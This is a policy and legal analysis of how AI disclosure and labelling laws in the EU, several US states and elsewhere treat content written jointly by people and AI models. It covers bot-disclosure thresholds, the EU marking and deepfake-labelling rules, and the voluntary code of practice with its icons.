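# How bot-disclosure and AI-labelling laws treat work written by people and machines together

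## What the laws ask for and what counts as mixed authorship

AI disclosure laws require companies, publishers and other users of AI to disclose its role in a conversation, text, picture or recording. The European Union, China, India, South Korea and several US states have such laws. Some cover bots, meaning automated accounts and chat programs that a person might mistake for a human. Others require a label or hidden signal on machine-produced content. The EU's rules are in Article 50 of its general AI law, the AI Act, and have applied since 2 August 2026. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized firms).

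Much of what people publish is partly human and partly AI-generated, but lawmakers mostly wrote these rules as if a text or picture were entirely one or the other. For example, a model might turn a councillor's page of notes into a speech, or shorten a story a reporter wrote. This report uses "mixed authorship" for any work to which both a person and an AI model contributed wording, images or sound. Lawmakers have to decide how much AI involvement, or what kind, triggers the duty to disclose. That threshold largely determines how a disclosure law treats mixed work.

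### Three duties and who bears them

An interaction disclosure tells people that they are dealing with an automated system and not a person. In the EU this duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under their own name. A company that sells a customer-service chatbot is a provider, and so is a town hall that builds one for its own website. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice must reach each person no later than the first exchange, and a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The duty is meant to protect people who take a chatbot for a human adviser and so may rely too heavily on its answers. It covers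 only direct contact with the system, so it does not apply to someone reading an article that a chatbot helped to write.

A machine-readable mark is a signal in a file, such as a watermark or metadata, that software can read as a sign of AI origin. Providers must also add this mark and supply a way to detect it, so that people can tell AI-generated or AI-altered material from other material and verify where it came from. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models as the new rules took effect. Generative systems already on the EU market before August had a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky (2026) noted that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

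Work that a person helped make can still fall under the marking duty. The European Commission counts content that combines human and AI material as synthetic if the model did more than standard editing. Standard editing means preparing existing content for publication without generating new content or materially changing it. The mark does not have to show how the work was divided between person and machine, because providers need not keep a full history of a file's origin and later changes. Someone who runs the detection tool may therefore learn that a model was used, but not how much it contributed.

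A visible label is a notice or icon that a reader, viewer or listener can perceive without special tools. In the EU, the deployer must supply it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Deployers must label deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble something real and would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless an exception applies. They cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark instead, because an ordinary reader would not see it. The labels are meant to prevent impersonation, fraud, misinformation and the damage these do to democratic debate. Outside the EU, New York now requires labels on advertisements that use AI-generated people in place of actors,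 as the Associated Press reported in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026).

The EU duty to label falls on the deployer, the party that controls the AI system, so several parties can handle a mixed work when only one of them has to label it. A newspaper is a deployer, but staff journalists who follow its instructions are not separate deployers. A company that orders an advertisement from an agency is not a deployer if it takes no part in deciding whether or how the agency uses AI. Neither is a platform that only hosts the result. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require them to.

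### Five kinds of threshold

The tests in force or under debate fall into five kinds:

- Share of the work: did a model produce a substantial part of it?
- Change of meaning: did the model alter the material's meaning, style or intent, or only tidy it?
- Human review: did a competent person deliberately examine the substance, including the facts, before publication?
- Human authorship: did a person contribute enough to count as an author of the work?
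- Likely deception: would the audience wrongly take the result for authentic or truthful?

The AI Act uses three of these, each for a different purpose. A provider's duty to mark an output depends on whether the meaning has changed. A deployer does not have to label a text that a human has reviewed, provided that an identifiable person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility, the ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. Likely deception is part of the definition of a deepfake.

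The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), a bill usually called the FAIR News Act, would require a conspicuous notice on news content that was "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI, a test of how much of the work the AI produced. The bill exempts anything eligible for copyright registration, and since US copyright protects only what humans authored, the exemption works as a test of human authorship. The New York State Broadcasters Association, which opposed the bill, calls the exemption "significant" in its *NY Legislative Update*. Both chambers passed the bill in June 2026, which left Governor Kathy Hochul until 31 December to sign or veto it, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). The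 bill does not define "substantially", and in the same article an assistant professor of journalism at New York University complained that "substantial" has no clear meaning in a newsroom. The professor asked whether polishing grammar would be acceptable while using a model for research would not.

The choice of threshold seems to depend on which harm lawmakers want to prevent. If they worry that nobody has checked AI-written news, a competent check largely removes that worry, and it makes sense to drop the label afterwards. The findings at the start of New York's bill mention false and plagiarised content, but they also declare a strong state interest in "the preservation of human news work". A test of how much of the work a human did serves that interest better than a test of whether anybody read it through.

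The tests also depend on different kinds of evidence. Judging whether a model changed the meaning requires comparing its input with its output. Whether a person reviewed the text depends on what that person did, which the finished text may not show. Deception depends on the audience and setting, so the same picture may need a label in a news report but not where nobody expects it to be real.

### One article in five versions

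Suppose that a residents' group publishes a 600-word article about a town council's decision on the local water supply. The article might come about in any of these ways:

1. A person writes it and a model corrects the grammar.
2. A person writes it and a model rewrites the style and structure.
3. A model drafts it from the person's notes, and the person checks the facts and rewrites a third.
4. A model drafts it and the person only skims the draft before publishing.
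5. The work goes as in version 3, but a model substantively rewrites the text after the person has signed it off.

Readers could easily mistake one version for another, but the thresholds would still classify them differently. In version 3 the person wrote about 200 of the 600 words and takes responsibility for every fact. That would probably count against the group under a share test and in its favour under a review test. Version 2 is also hard to classify, because the information and the argument are the person's but hardly any of their original sentences may remain. Version 4 could match version 3 almost word for word if the model's draft were good, and the difference is whether somebody checked the text. In version 5 somebody did check a text properly, but readers never see that text.

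Whether the EU's labelling rule applies to the group depends on the article's subject, how it is published and who publishes it. The subject qualifies because the European Commission counts public administration and services, including at local level, as matters of public interest. One of its examples of text that needs a label or a human review is an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. Posting on an open web page counts as publication, unlike sending a message to a small closed chat group. The rule excludes natural persons who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity, so a single resident who posted the article on a personal account would probably not have to label it. The example assumes the group is a registered association that publishes on its own site. Such an association is not a natural person and looks much more like a deployer.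 In both cases, the model's provider has to mark the model's output, unless the model made only minor edits.

The deception test does not apply while the article is only text, because the AI Act's definition of a deepfake covers only images, sound and video. It would apply if the group added, for example, an AI-generated photograph of a dried-up reservoir. In New York, the FAIR News Act's definition of news media includes websites and newsletters that provide news and sets no minimum size, so it could plausibly cover a residents' bulletin.

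### How common mixed work is

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) measures how often articles of this sort appear. The researchers collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, commercial software that estimates from the text itself whether a model produced it. Pangram classed each article as human-written, AI-generated or mixed, where "mixed" means that it classed some passages as human and others as machine-made.

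The detector flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. Mixed articles made up 42.7% of the 17,059 flagged. Of the 1,453 writers with any flagged work, slightly more than half published mainly mixed articles. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles at smaller papers, compared with 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000.

At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces and 0.71% of other news articles over the same summer. About 86% of the flagged pieces in each group were mixed. This is consistent with a 2025 survey, cited by Russell and colleagues, in which more than half of journalists used AI to edit their work and only about a third used it to generate text.

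These figures come from a detector rather than from writers' admissions, and the research team included staff of Pangram Labs, which makes the detector. In published tests, though, its false-alarm rate on news text was well below the rates of use it found. A more serious limit here is that the label "mixed" does not show who did what. The residents' article could be labelled mixed in version 3, where the person rewrote a third of a machine draft, and perhaps also in version 2, where the machine rewrote the person's text. Version 1 would probably pass as human-written, so the count is likely to miss the lightest kind of help. The figures also describe the summer of 2025, when use was climbing. The flagged share of opinion pieces at the three national papers had risen from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, so use is probably higher now.

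Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 had a policy that allowed its use, and two had banned it. Not disclosing AI use was probably lawful. The FAIR News Act, which the Ethics and Journalism Initiative says has advanced further than any other state bill on AI in news, had not yet passed.

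The same team checked 100 articles the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written, and found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human ones. This is some support for tying disclosure to review. But the comparison left out mixed articles, so it does not show whether partial human involvement reduces these errors.

A writer may not know that their work is mixed. The detector classed one story in the Calexico Chronicle, a local paper in California, as human-written, but a quotation in it about a grant for school grounds looked machine-made. Russell and colleagues think the reporter probably received the quotation in that form from the source.

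## When an account or a conversation counts as a bot

Accounts and conversations, like newspaper articles, can mix human and machine work. A campaign worker may write some of an account's posts and leave the rest to software, or a support agent may send customers replies that a model suggested. Laws on interaction disclosure must settle whether each such case requires a notice. Under California's 2018 law, the answer depends on how much of an account's activity is automated. Under many later state laws, it depends on whether a reasonable person would think they were talking to a human, and under EU law, on whether the person is dealing with the AI system directly.

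### California's bot law

California's Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001) was the first US law of its kind and took effect on 1 July 2019. Its central rule, now in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate with someone in California online when all of these conditions hold:

- The person using the bot intends to mislead the other party about its artificial identity.
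- The purpose is to deceive that party knowingly about the content of the communication.
- The aim is to encourage a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who discloses clearly and conspicuously that the bot is a bot avoids liability.

The conditions leave out much that many people would call deceptive. Suppose a furniture shop runs an automated account under the name Emma, and customers think Emma is a shop assistant. If everything the account posts about the furniture is true, the shop has misled customers about who is writing, but arguably not about the content. The residents' group from the earlier example could probably run an undisclosed bot to campaign against the council's decision on the water supply, because a council decision is not an election. Intent is also hard to prove, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Siri*, and the statute sets no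 penalty of its own.

*Business and Professions Code section 17940* narrows the law further by defining a bot as an automated online account for which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts "are not the result of a person". This test applies to the share of an account's activity that does not come from a person, not to the wording of a text. The section does not define "substantially all" or explain what makes a post the result of a person. It also defines "person" to include companies and associations, so a company could argue from the literal wording that its chatbot's posts are the result of a person, namely the company. A court would probably reject that argument because it would leave the law with almost nothing to cover.

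### Why the bill shrank

State Senator Robert Hertzberg's original bill was much broader. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) describes the version of March 2018, which covered any software designed to mimic a person so well that a reasonable person could not tell it was artificial. Anyone using a bot still had to intend to mislead, but did not have to be trying to sell something or sway an election. Platforms with at least 50 million monthly US visitors would have had to let users report suspected bots and decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove each one.

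The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, opposed the bill. In an April letter, EFF (2018) asked how a platform could be expected to recognise a bot that, by the bill's own definition, a reasonable person could not. In a second letter, EFF (2018) urged Hertzberg to withdraw the bill, focusing on the First Amendment, the US Constitution's free-speech guarantee. EFF argued that a bot often carries a person's own speech, processed through a program, so a label on every bot would burden poetry, satire and political speech, and would spoil art projects that depend on the audience not knowing that a bot is involved. EFF also argued that the requirement would force people to make a statement they would not otherwise make, and that enforcing it might expose anonymous speakers.

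In the same letter, EFF pointed out that a platform cannot easily tell whether a bot, a human or a "centaur" (its word for a human-machine team) controls an account. Platforms can guess from typing rhythm or mouse movements, but such checks might flag a disabled person who dictates posts. With a 72-hour deadline and a legal duty to act, platforms would probably have labelled or removed some human accounts by mistake.

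Hertzberg's office worked with EFF on amendments. The final text dropped the platforms' duties and applied only where a sale or an election was involved. After the governor signed it, EFF called the result a crucial victory and wrote that the new definition would spare people who use holiday auto-replies or schedule their posts. EFF also incorrectly described the law as limited to platforms with 10 million or more monthly US visitors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) uses that number to define "online platform", but the prohibition covers communication "online", which means on any public-facing website or app, including a small shop's site.

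### Three hybrids under the California test

A person who reads and approves every model-written post is probably not running a bot. Each post appears only because that person decided to publish it, so it is at least partly the result of a person. It is also hard to call an account automated when someone has to approve each post by hand. This reading is less convincing if the person approves hundreds of posts an hour without looking at them. Even so, the definition seems to fit automated posting better than automated writing, as might be expected of a law from 2018.

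An account that is half automated falls outside the definition, because half is not "substantially all". What to count is less clear. If software likes and reposts 950 items a month and a person writes all 50 of the account's original posts, software performs 95% of the activity but none of the writing. The definition refers to "actions or posts" and gives no way to weigh one against the other.

A support agent who sends suggested replies is in much the same position as the person who approves posts. The agent's employer has a further defence, because most support messages are not meant to deceive anyone about their content and many are unrelated to a sale.

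Consumers Union, then the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, considered it a serious flaw that the final bill would not cover accounts run by people and machines together. In a letter sent a month before the governor signed the bill, Consumers Union (2018) argued that most fraudulent accounts were probably "automation-aided" but driven by humans, for example by one person running 100 accounts as a full-time job. It asked legislators to target artificial amplification instead of automation. EFF had the opposite concern about the early bill, which it feared would cover human-machine teams.

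Consumers Union seems to have been right about the consequence, since anyone who wants to stay below a threshold close to 100% automation can add a person. But its alternative also had difficulties. Consumers Union conceded in the letter that it was unclear how to separate a fraudster's tools from the scheduling tools that ordinary users rely on.

### The attempt to amend it

California has not changed this definition, although the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), or AB 410, would have. The bill redefined a bot as an account or application whose actions or posts are substantially all outputs of generative AI. That wording would have covered the account of a person who approves every model-written post, because the posts are still a model's output. The bill would also have required any bot that a reasonable person could take for a human to identify itself when it first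 communicated with someone, whatever its purpose, and to answer truthfully if asked.

However, the duty applied only to someone who used a bot to communicate "autonomously". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), the bill's author agreed to this limit to exempt bots with "some form of human oversight". The duty would again not have applied to the approver or the support agent, this time because a person checked the output. The bill did not specify how much checking was enough.

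EFF objected in 2025, as it had in 2018, that a general duty to disclose would violate the First Amendment. The committee's analysis called this debatable, arguing that a programmer who writes a chatbot's answers in advance is speaking through it, but nobody decides in advance what a generative model will output. It drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in the Supreme Court case *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that technology may weaken the link between an AI system's actions and a human's right to speak. The analysis also conceded that someone might tune a bot so closely to their own message that a disclosure duty would affect their rights. If this is correct, the constitutional case for requiring disclosure weakens as the human share grows, which gives lawmakers a legal reason to exempt mixed accounts.

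The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) lists Microsoft among the bill's supporters. But a committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, and it went no further. California enacted a different chatbot law in September 2026, and that law's official summary still describes the 2018 rule as existing law.

### What a reasonable person would believe

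The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), in force since September 2025, applies when a business uses a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade and commerce in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to believe that they are engaging with a human being. The business must then notify the consumer clearly and conspicuously that they are not. The law does not require an intention to deceive or any particular share of automation, so the furniture shop would need a notice for Emma in Maine even if every statement about the furniture were true. The advocacy group Public Citizen promotes a similar test in its *Model State Law*, under which a business can break the rule even if no consumer was deceived.

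Hertzberg's first draft also contained a reasonable-person test. EFF's practical objection to it was that platforms would have to identify other people's bots. Maine's law avoids most of this problem by placing the duty on the business that uses the chatbot, because the business knows what it is running.

Under the Maine test, it is fairly clear that a customer is dealing with a human if a support agent reads each suggested reply and decides whether to send it. This holds even if a model wrote every sentence, because the law concerns whom consumers believe they are dealing with, not who they believe wrote the words. A chat that starts with a bot and passes to a human probably needs a notice for the automated part. The case is harder when an employee approves replies in dozens of chats at once without reading them. A court might decide that nobody was attending to those customers, though they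 would reasonably think somebody was.

California has now adopted a similar test for large companies. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the new law, which bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from representing a customer service chatbot as human. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to think it is human. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027 if it follows the state's usual timetable. It applies to systems that give customers "adaptive, human-like responses", so it probably does not cover a tool that only suggests wording to a human agent.

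In Utah, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, a business in an ordinary transaction has to disclose AI only after a consumer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human or AI. In regulated occupations, higher-risk interactions, such as those involving health, financial or legal services, require a prominent disclosure whether or not anyone asks. A business can avoid penalties for failing to answer if its AI discloses that it is AI at the start of the interaction and throughout.

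This kind of rule partly suits mixed service, because an employee who is asked can explain that a model drafts the replies and a person checks them. But it does little for customers who don't know to ask.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are AI systems that can keep up a social or emotional relationship with a user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with laws on these chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the rest were due to follow in 2027. The laws require operators to respond to signs of suicidal intent, and most add protections for minors. Disclosure is partly meant to stop users from forgetting that they are talking to an AI system.

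State chatbot laws differ in which systems they cover. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot Laws*, found that the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover almost any conversational AI service open to the public. Those in California, Connecticut and Washington cover systems capable of sustaining a relationship, which probably includes many general-purpose assistants. Those in New York and four other states cover only systems designed to sustain a relationship. Most of the laws exempt customer service bots, although Georgia's and Washington's cover them if they build relationships with customers or, in some cases, provoke emotional responses.

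Most of these states require a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. Colorado, Georgia, New York, Rhode Island and Washington require one regardless. Those five states and Connecticut require operators to repeat the notice every three hours during continued use. An unconditional notice avoids disputes about what users would have realised, but it works less well for a service that uses both AI and staff, because a standing message that the user is talking to AI becomes false when a person takes over.

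Washington will also require operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human. Eichen and Leong report that Connecticut has the same rule, including when a user asks directly. But Tobey and colleagues write that only Washington applies the rule to all users and that other states limit it to minors. An operator in Connecticut would be safer assuming the stricter reading. Hawaii has a similar rule for users who seek or receive help in a crisis.

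A ban on chatbots denying that they are AI goes further than a notice requirement, since a chatbot can display a correct label and still deny being AI later in the conversation. According to Eichen and Leong, operators will have to prevent such denials even in role play. That could affect fiction that a user and a model write together. If the user asks the model to play a ship's captain, and another character asks the captain whether he is human, the natural answer is yes. The user knows it is a story, so nobody is deceived. A reasonable-person test could allow that answer, but a ban on the denial itself may not.

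### Direct interaction under the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the AI Act applies to AI systems intended to interact directly with people. The European Commission interprets interaction as a two-way exchange, which can be as short as one question and one answer. Simple rule-based replies, such as a traditional out-of-office email, do not come from an AI system as the Act defines it. Translation, transcription and text-completion tools are not covered either, because they do not interact directly with people.

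Whether a mixed conversation needs a notice depends mainly on the word "directly". Contact is direct if the system itself communicates with the person, typically in real time or close to it, and indirect if it communicates through a human. The Commission's examples of indirect contact are customer service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate, and a person who passes on a model's output. Someone who relays model text is outside Article 50(1) only if humans have "properly reviewed" the output and sent it "as the main interlocutors". The duty still applies if staff are merely able to step in.

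The support agent who reads the suggestions, corrects some and rejects others meets these conditions, but a company that sends replies automatically while a supervisor watches a screen does not. It is unclear whether an agent who clicks "send" on every suggestion within two seconds meets them, because the guidelines do not specify how carefully someone must review a chat message. The same uncertainty applies to the person who approves every post.

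When a service mixes AI responses with human material, the European Commission requires disclosure for the specific outputs that are AI-generated. An account that replies to people automatically half the time would need notices for those replies in the EU, whereas in California it would not count as a bot. The EU approach gives people more information, but it works only if the service tracks which messages the system generated.

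AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as booking or handling correspondence, must disclose that they are artificial and also on whose behalf they are acting. If a provider cannot predict whether an agent will interact with people during a task, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. The same email may therefore require disclosure or not, depending on whether a person or an agent sends it. If a tenant asks a model to draft a complaint, reads it and sends it to the landlord, Article 50(1) does not require a notice. If the tenant's agent writes and sends the complaint itself, the landlord should learn that an AI system sent it and for whom.

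The notice has to make explicit that the other party is artificial. Calling the system an "assistant" is too vague, and so is a general statement that services on a website use AI. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or AI companions. Providers must also design the system to disclose that it is artificial whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused.

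A provider need not give notice if the AI interaction is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The provider has to show this, taking into account everyone likely to use the system, not only its intended customers. The Commission limits the exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, and it does not accept that people will recognise a chatbot just because they know chatbots exist. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game where the AI is obvious to every player. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify if users may think its replies come from a human. A provider also cannot rely on the exception for a system open to the general public if the users include children, elderly people or others for whom the interaction is less obvious. A shop's chatbot that most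 adults would recognise might therefore need no notice in Maine but still need one in the EU.

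## Where the EU draws the line between editing and generating

The provider's duty to mark under Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to what an AI system produces, whoever reads it. When a support agent reads and sends a reply that a model drafted, Article 50(1) does not require notice to the customer, but the model's provider may still have to mark the draft.

In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes between generating content, usually from a prompt, and manipulating existing content. Both can require a mark, and the rule sets no minimum for the share of the content made by AI. A photograph that a person took counts as synthetic if a model adds a single figure that changes the picture's meaning.

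### Outputs outside the rule

Some outputs need no mark, no matter how much of them a model wrote. The European Commission excludes very short ones, such as single words, image captions and descriptions for screen readers. Headlines are not on its list, though they are about as short as captions. Source code is also outside the rule, including the plain-language comments that explain it. A program that a person and a model wrote together therefore needs no mark, but its manual probably does.

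The Commission's reason is that marks serve little purpose on content that people are not meant to read, check or act on. This reasoning fits messages between machines better than source code, which programmers read regularly. In film, games and advertising, providers have to mark only the system's final output, not the intermediate versions that stay inside the production process.

### Two exceptions for light changes

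Two exceptions in Article 50(2) matter for mixed authorship. One covers systems that assist with standard editing, such as small corrections to grammar, readability or format before publication. The other covers systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. A provider justifies relying on the first by the kind of task the system performs, and on the second by comparing the system's input with its output.

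In practice, the tests for standard editing and substantial alteration are nearly the same. The European Commission writes that editing stops being standard once it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent", and it uses the same three words to explain substantial alteration. It also applies the exceptions to each output separately. If a chatbot corrects the commas in one text and writes another from scratch, only the second needs a mark.

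The guidelines include long lists of examples, which are easier to compare side by side:

| Material | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a text | Correcting grammar and spelling; light polishing that leaves the style alone | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| New version of a text or conversation | Translation; transcription | Summary |
| Light and colour in a picture | Minor corrections; turning black and white into colour | Extreme changes that alter the message |
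| Objects and background | Removing dust spots; deleting or obscuring a background; filling in edges to fit a new format | Adding, removing or replacing objects or people in a way that changes the meaning |
| Faces and bodies | Removing red-eye; blurring a face | Replacing a face; altering body shape or skin colour |
| Voices | A synthetic voice that lets a disabled person communicate | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |

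The Commission's voice examples show most clearly what it is trying to protect. Someone who has lost the ability to speak might type a sentence and have software read it out in a copy of their voice. The recording needs no mark, even though the sound is entirely synthetic, because the message is the person's own. If the same software made a councillor appear to say something they never said, it would have to mark the recording.

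### Can providers apply the test consistently?

The test works well for the simplest cases. Few people would want an essay marked because software corrected its spelling, or would object to a mark on a photograph with a new face in it. Providers are also well placed to apply the test, because their systems receive the input and produce the output.

The limit is much harder to apply to rewriting. The European Commission defines it as a change to meaning, style *or* intent, but its example of rewriting that needs a mark refers to changes in style, structure *and* meaning. If a model turns a stiff report into a chatty one and keeps every fact, the definition would require a mark, but a provider could argue from the example that none is needed. The law firm William Fry, in *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, reads the example as if it said "or", which fits the definition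 better and is safer for a provider to follow.

"Style" is also a problem, because the Commission exempts minor stylistic polishing only if it does not change the style. This presumably allows a few smoother sentences but not a new tone, and the guidelines do not specify how much change is too much. Intent is even harder to judge, because a system has the text and the instruction but often no information about what the writer was trying to achieve.

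The test is difficult to reconcile with exempting translations but requiring a mark on summaries. A translation replaces every word and may well change the style, while a careful summary may use only the author's own sentences and preserve the main point. One possible justification is that whoever summarises decides what to leave out, whereas a translator is supposed to keep everything. But colouring an old photograph is also exempt, even though the model has to invent details such as the colour of a coat.

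According to the law firm Covington (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of 8 May treated translating text and colourising black-and-white pictures as substantive changes that needed a mark. The final version, dated 20 July, moved both to the exempt list without explaining why. If the Commission could read the same words of the Act in opposite ways within eleven weeks, two providers could easily disagree about a case that is on neither list. The guidelines call for substantial alteration to be assessed case by case, but a large provider has to do this automatically for an enormous number of outputs.

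Many providers will probably avoid the problem by marking nearly everything that a general chatbot writes, and rely on the exceptions only for dedicated spelling or translation tools. They may do this because the exceptions remove the duty to mark but do not forbid marking. But the marks would then be less informative, since an article written by a person could carry one just because a model had corrected its commas. The European Commission expects a reliable system to distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from other content, and marking nearly everything would make that distinction harder to draw.

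### Partly altered pictures and the deepfake test

Whether a deployer has to put a visible label on a picture depends on a different test. The European Commission divides the Act's definition of a deepfake into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- The content closely resembles its subject, though it need not be identical.
- The subject exists, or plausibly could exist or have existed.
- The subject is a person, an object, a place, an animal or other living thing, or an event.
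- The content would falsely appear to somebody to be authentic or truthful.

The second condition can cover invented things as well as real ones, provided that they are realistic. An invented reservoir can qualify, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot.

The fourth condition will probably decide most cases of partly altered pictures. "Authentic" refers to where the content came from and how it was made, and "truthful" to whether what it shows is correct. An AI-generated photograph of a reservoir that really has dried up would be truthful about the water level, but it could still be a deepfake because nobody took it. The deployer's intentions do not matter. The deployer must consider everyone who can reasonably be expected to see the picture, including children and older people, and a picture that would mislead some of them may meet the condition.

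Minor alterations do not normally turn a real picture into a deepfake. The Commission's examples include correcting the colours, reducing noise and removing a passer-by from the background. In its advertising examples, much depends on which part of the picture AI has changed. An AI-generated image of a product is a deepfake if it can mislead people about the product, for instance by making it look better than it is. A picture of a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is not a deepfake, even if the landscape fills most of the picture, as long as the advertisement is unlikely to mislead people about the car.

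The Commission treats films similarly. A film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie is not a deepfake, but one with AI-generated actors probably is. The Commission is stricter about journalism, where substantial changes to the background may affect whether people should believe the picture.

This test seems easier to apply than one based on meaning, style or intent, because a deployer can ask what the audience will rely on. Some cases are still difficult. An AI-generated beach in a hotel advertisement would probably need a label, because people may well choose a hotel for its beach. AI-generated mountains behind a car probably wouldn't, because few people choose a car for the scenery in its advertisement. The residents' group could brighten a dull photograph of the reservoir without a label, but it would need one if it used AI to lower the waterline, even if only a small strip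 of the picture changed.

A picture may have to be marked even if it doesn't need a label. In the car advertisement, the image generator's provider would probably have to mark the result, because replacing the whole background goes well beyond cropping or colour correction. The advertiser, however, would not have to tell viewers anything.

When a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This lighter rule does not cover content that is purely informative or commercial. If a work is both creative and informative, the European Commission requires the ordinary label.

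### How the code of practice dropped its categories

A deployer who has to label mixed work must also decide what the label should say. Article 50(4) requires only a disclosure that AI generated or manipulated the content. The EU's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling originally went further. Six independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office led the drafting, which began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

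The European Commission published the first draft of its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* in December 2025. According to the law firm Ashurst's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the draft divided material into two categories. "Fully AI-generated" content, such as an image made from a prompt, had no authentic human-authored input. "AI-assisted" content involved both humans and AI. Examples included removing an object from a photograph, replacing a face or voice, and generating text in the style of a particular person. Another law firm, Freshfields, also lists beauty filters.

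These categories would have explicitly recognised mixed authorship, but "AI-assisted" was too broad to tell the audience much. A portrait with smoothed skin and a video with a swapped face would have had the same label, although the video is far more likely to deceive. A text would also have counted as AI-assisted if the model imitated a human writer, which is odd when that writer had no part in it.

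The experts removed the two categories from the second draft. In its 5 March announcement, *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), the European Commission said the revisions as a whole were meant to simplify commitments, add flexibility and reduce the compliance burden. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, added that they had made measures beyond the Act's obligations voluntary and left key definitions and exceptions to the Commission's guidelines. They did not say which of these reasons applied to the categories. The Act does not require deployers to sort their content into types, so a compulsory classification would have been hard to defend as merely explaining the law.

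The second draft did keep some ways of describing mixed work. Providers who signed would record in a file's metadata whether AI had generated or manipulated the content. Deployers could add a phrase such as "Manipulated with AI" to the label and, where the technology allowed, a second layer of detail about what had changed. Bontcheva and colleagues thought this second layer had promising effects on trust, but they left it optional because not every deployer would have the technology.

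A version of the categories returned in the final code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. It comes with three free icons, all optional. PayTechLaw's *EU AI Act new AI transparency icons explained* reproduces the instructions for them:

- The "Fully AI-Generated" icon is for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control, apart from prompting.
- The "Partially AI-Modified" icon is for existing human-made content that someone has altered with AI.
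- The basic icon is for any content that AI helped to create, and for deployers who add their own text or a second layer of detail.

The icon for partly modified content is meant for work that began as human-made. When a model writes a text and a person then rewrites some of it, neither specific icon fits. The result contains human-created elements, so it is not fully AI-generated, but it did not start as human-made. The basic icon fits, although it does not show that a person contributed. The first draft's "AI-assisted" category would have covered such work.

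PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) reports that users in the Commission's tests did better on every measure when the basic icon came with a word such as "modified". Even so, the code requires only the letters "AI" and encourages the extra word. The law firm Bird & Bird, whose analysis PPC Land summarises, suggests that copyright may be one reason, because a compulsory "generated" label could imply that a work had no human author and therefore no copyright protection. The European Commission's guidelines state that labelling a deepfake does not in itself affect its eligibility for copyright, but a publisher might still worry that an opponent in court would treat the word "generated" as an admission that the work had no human author.

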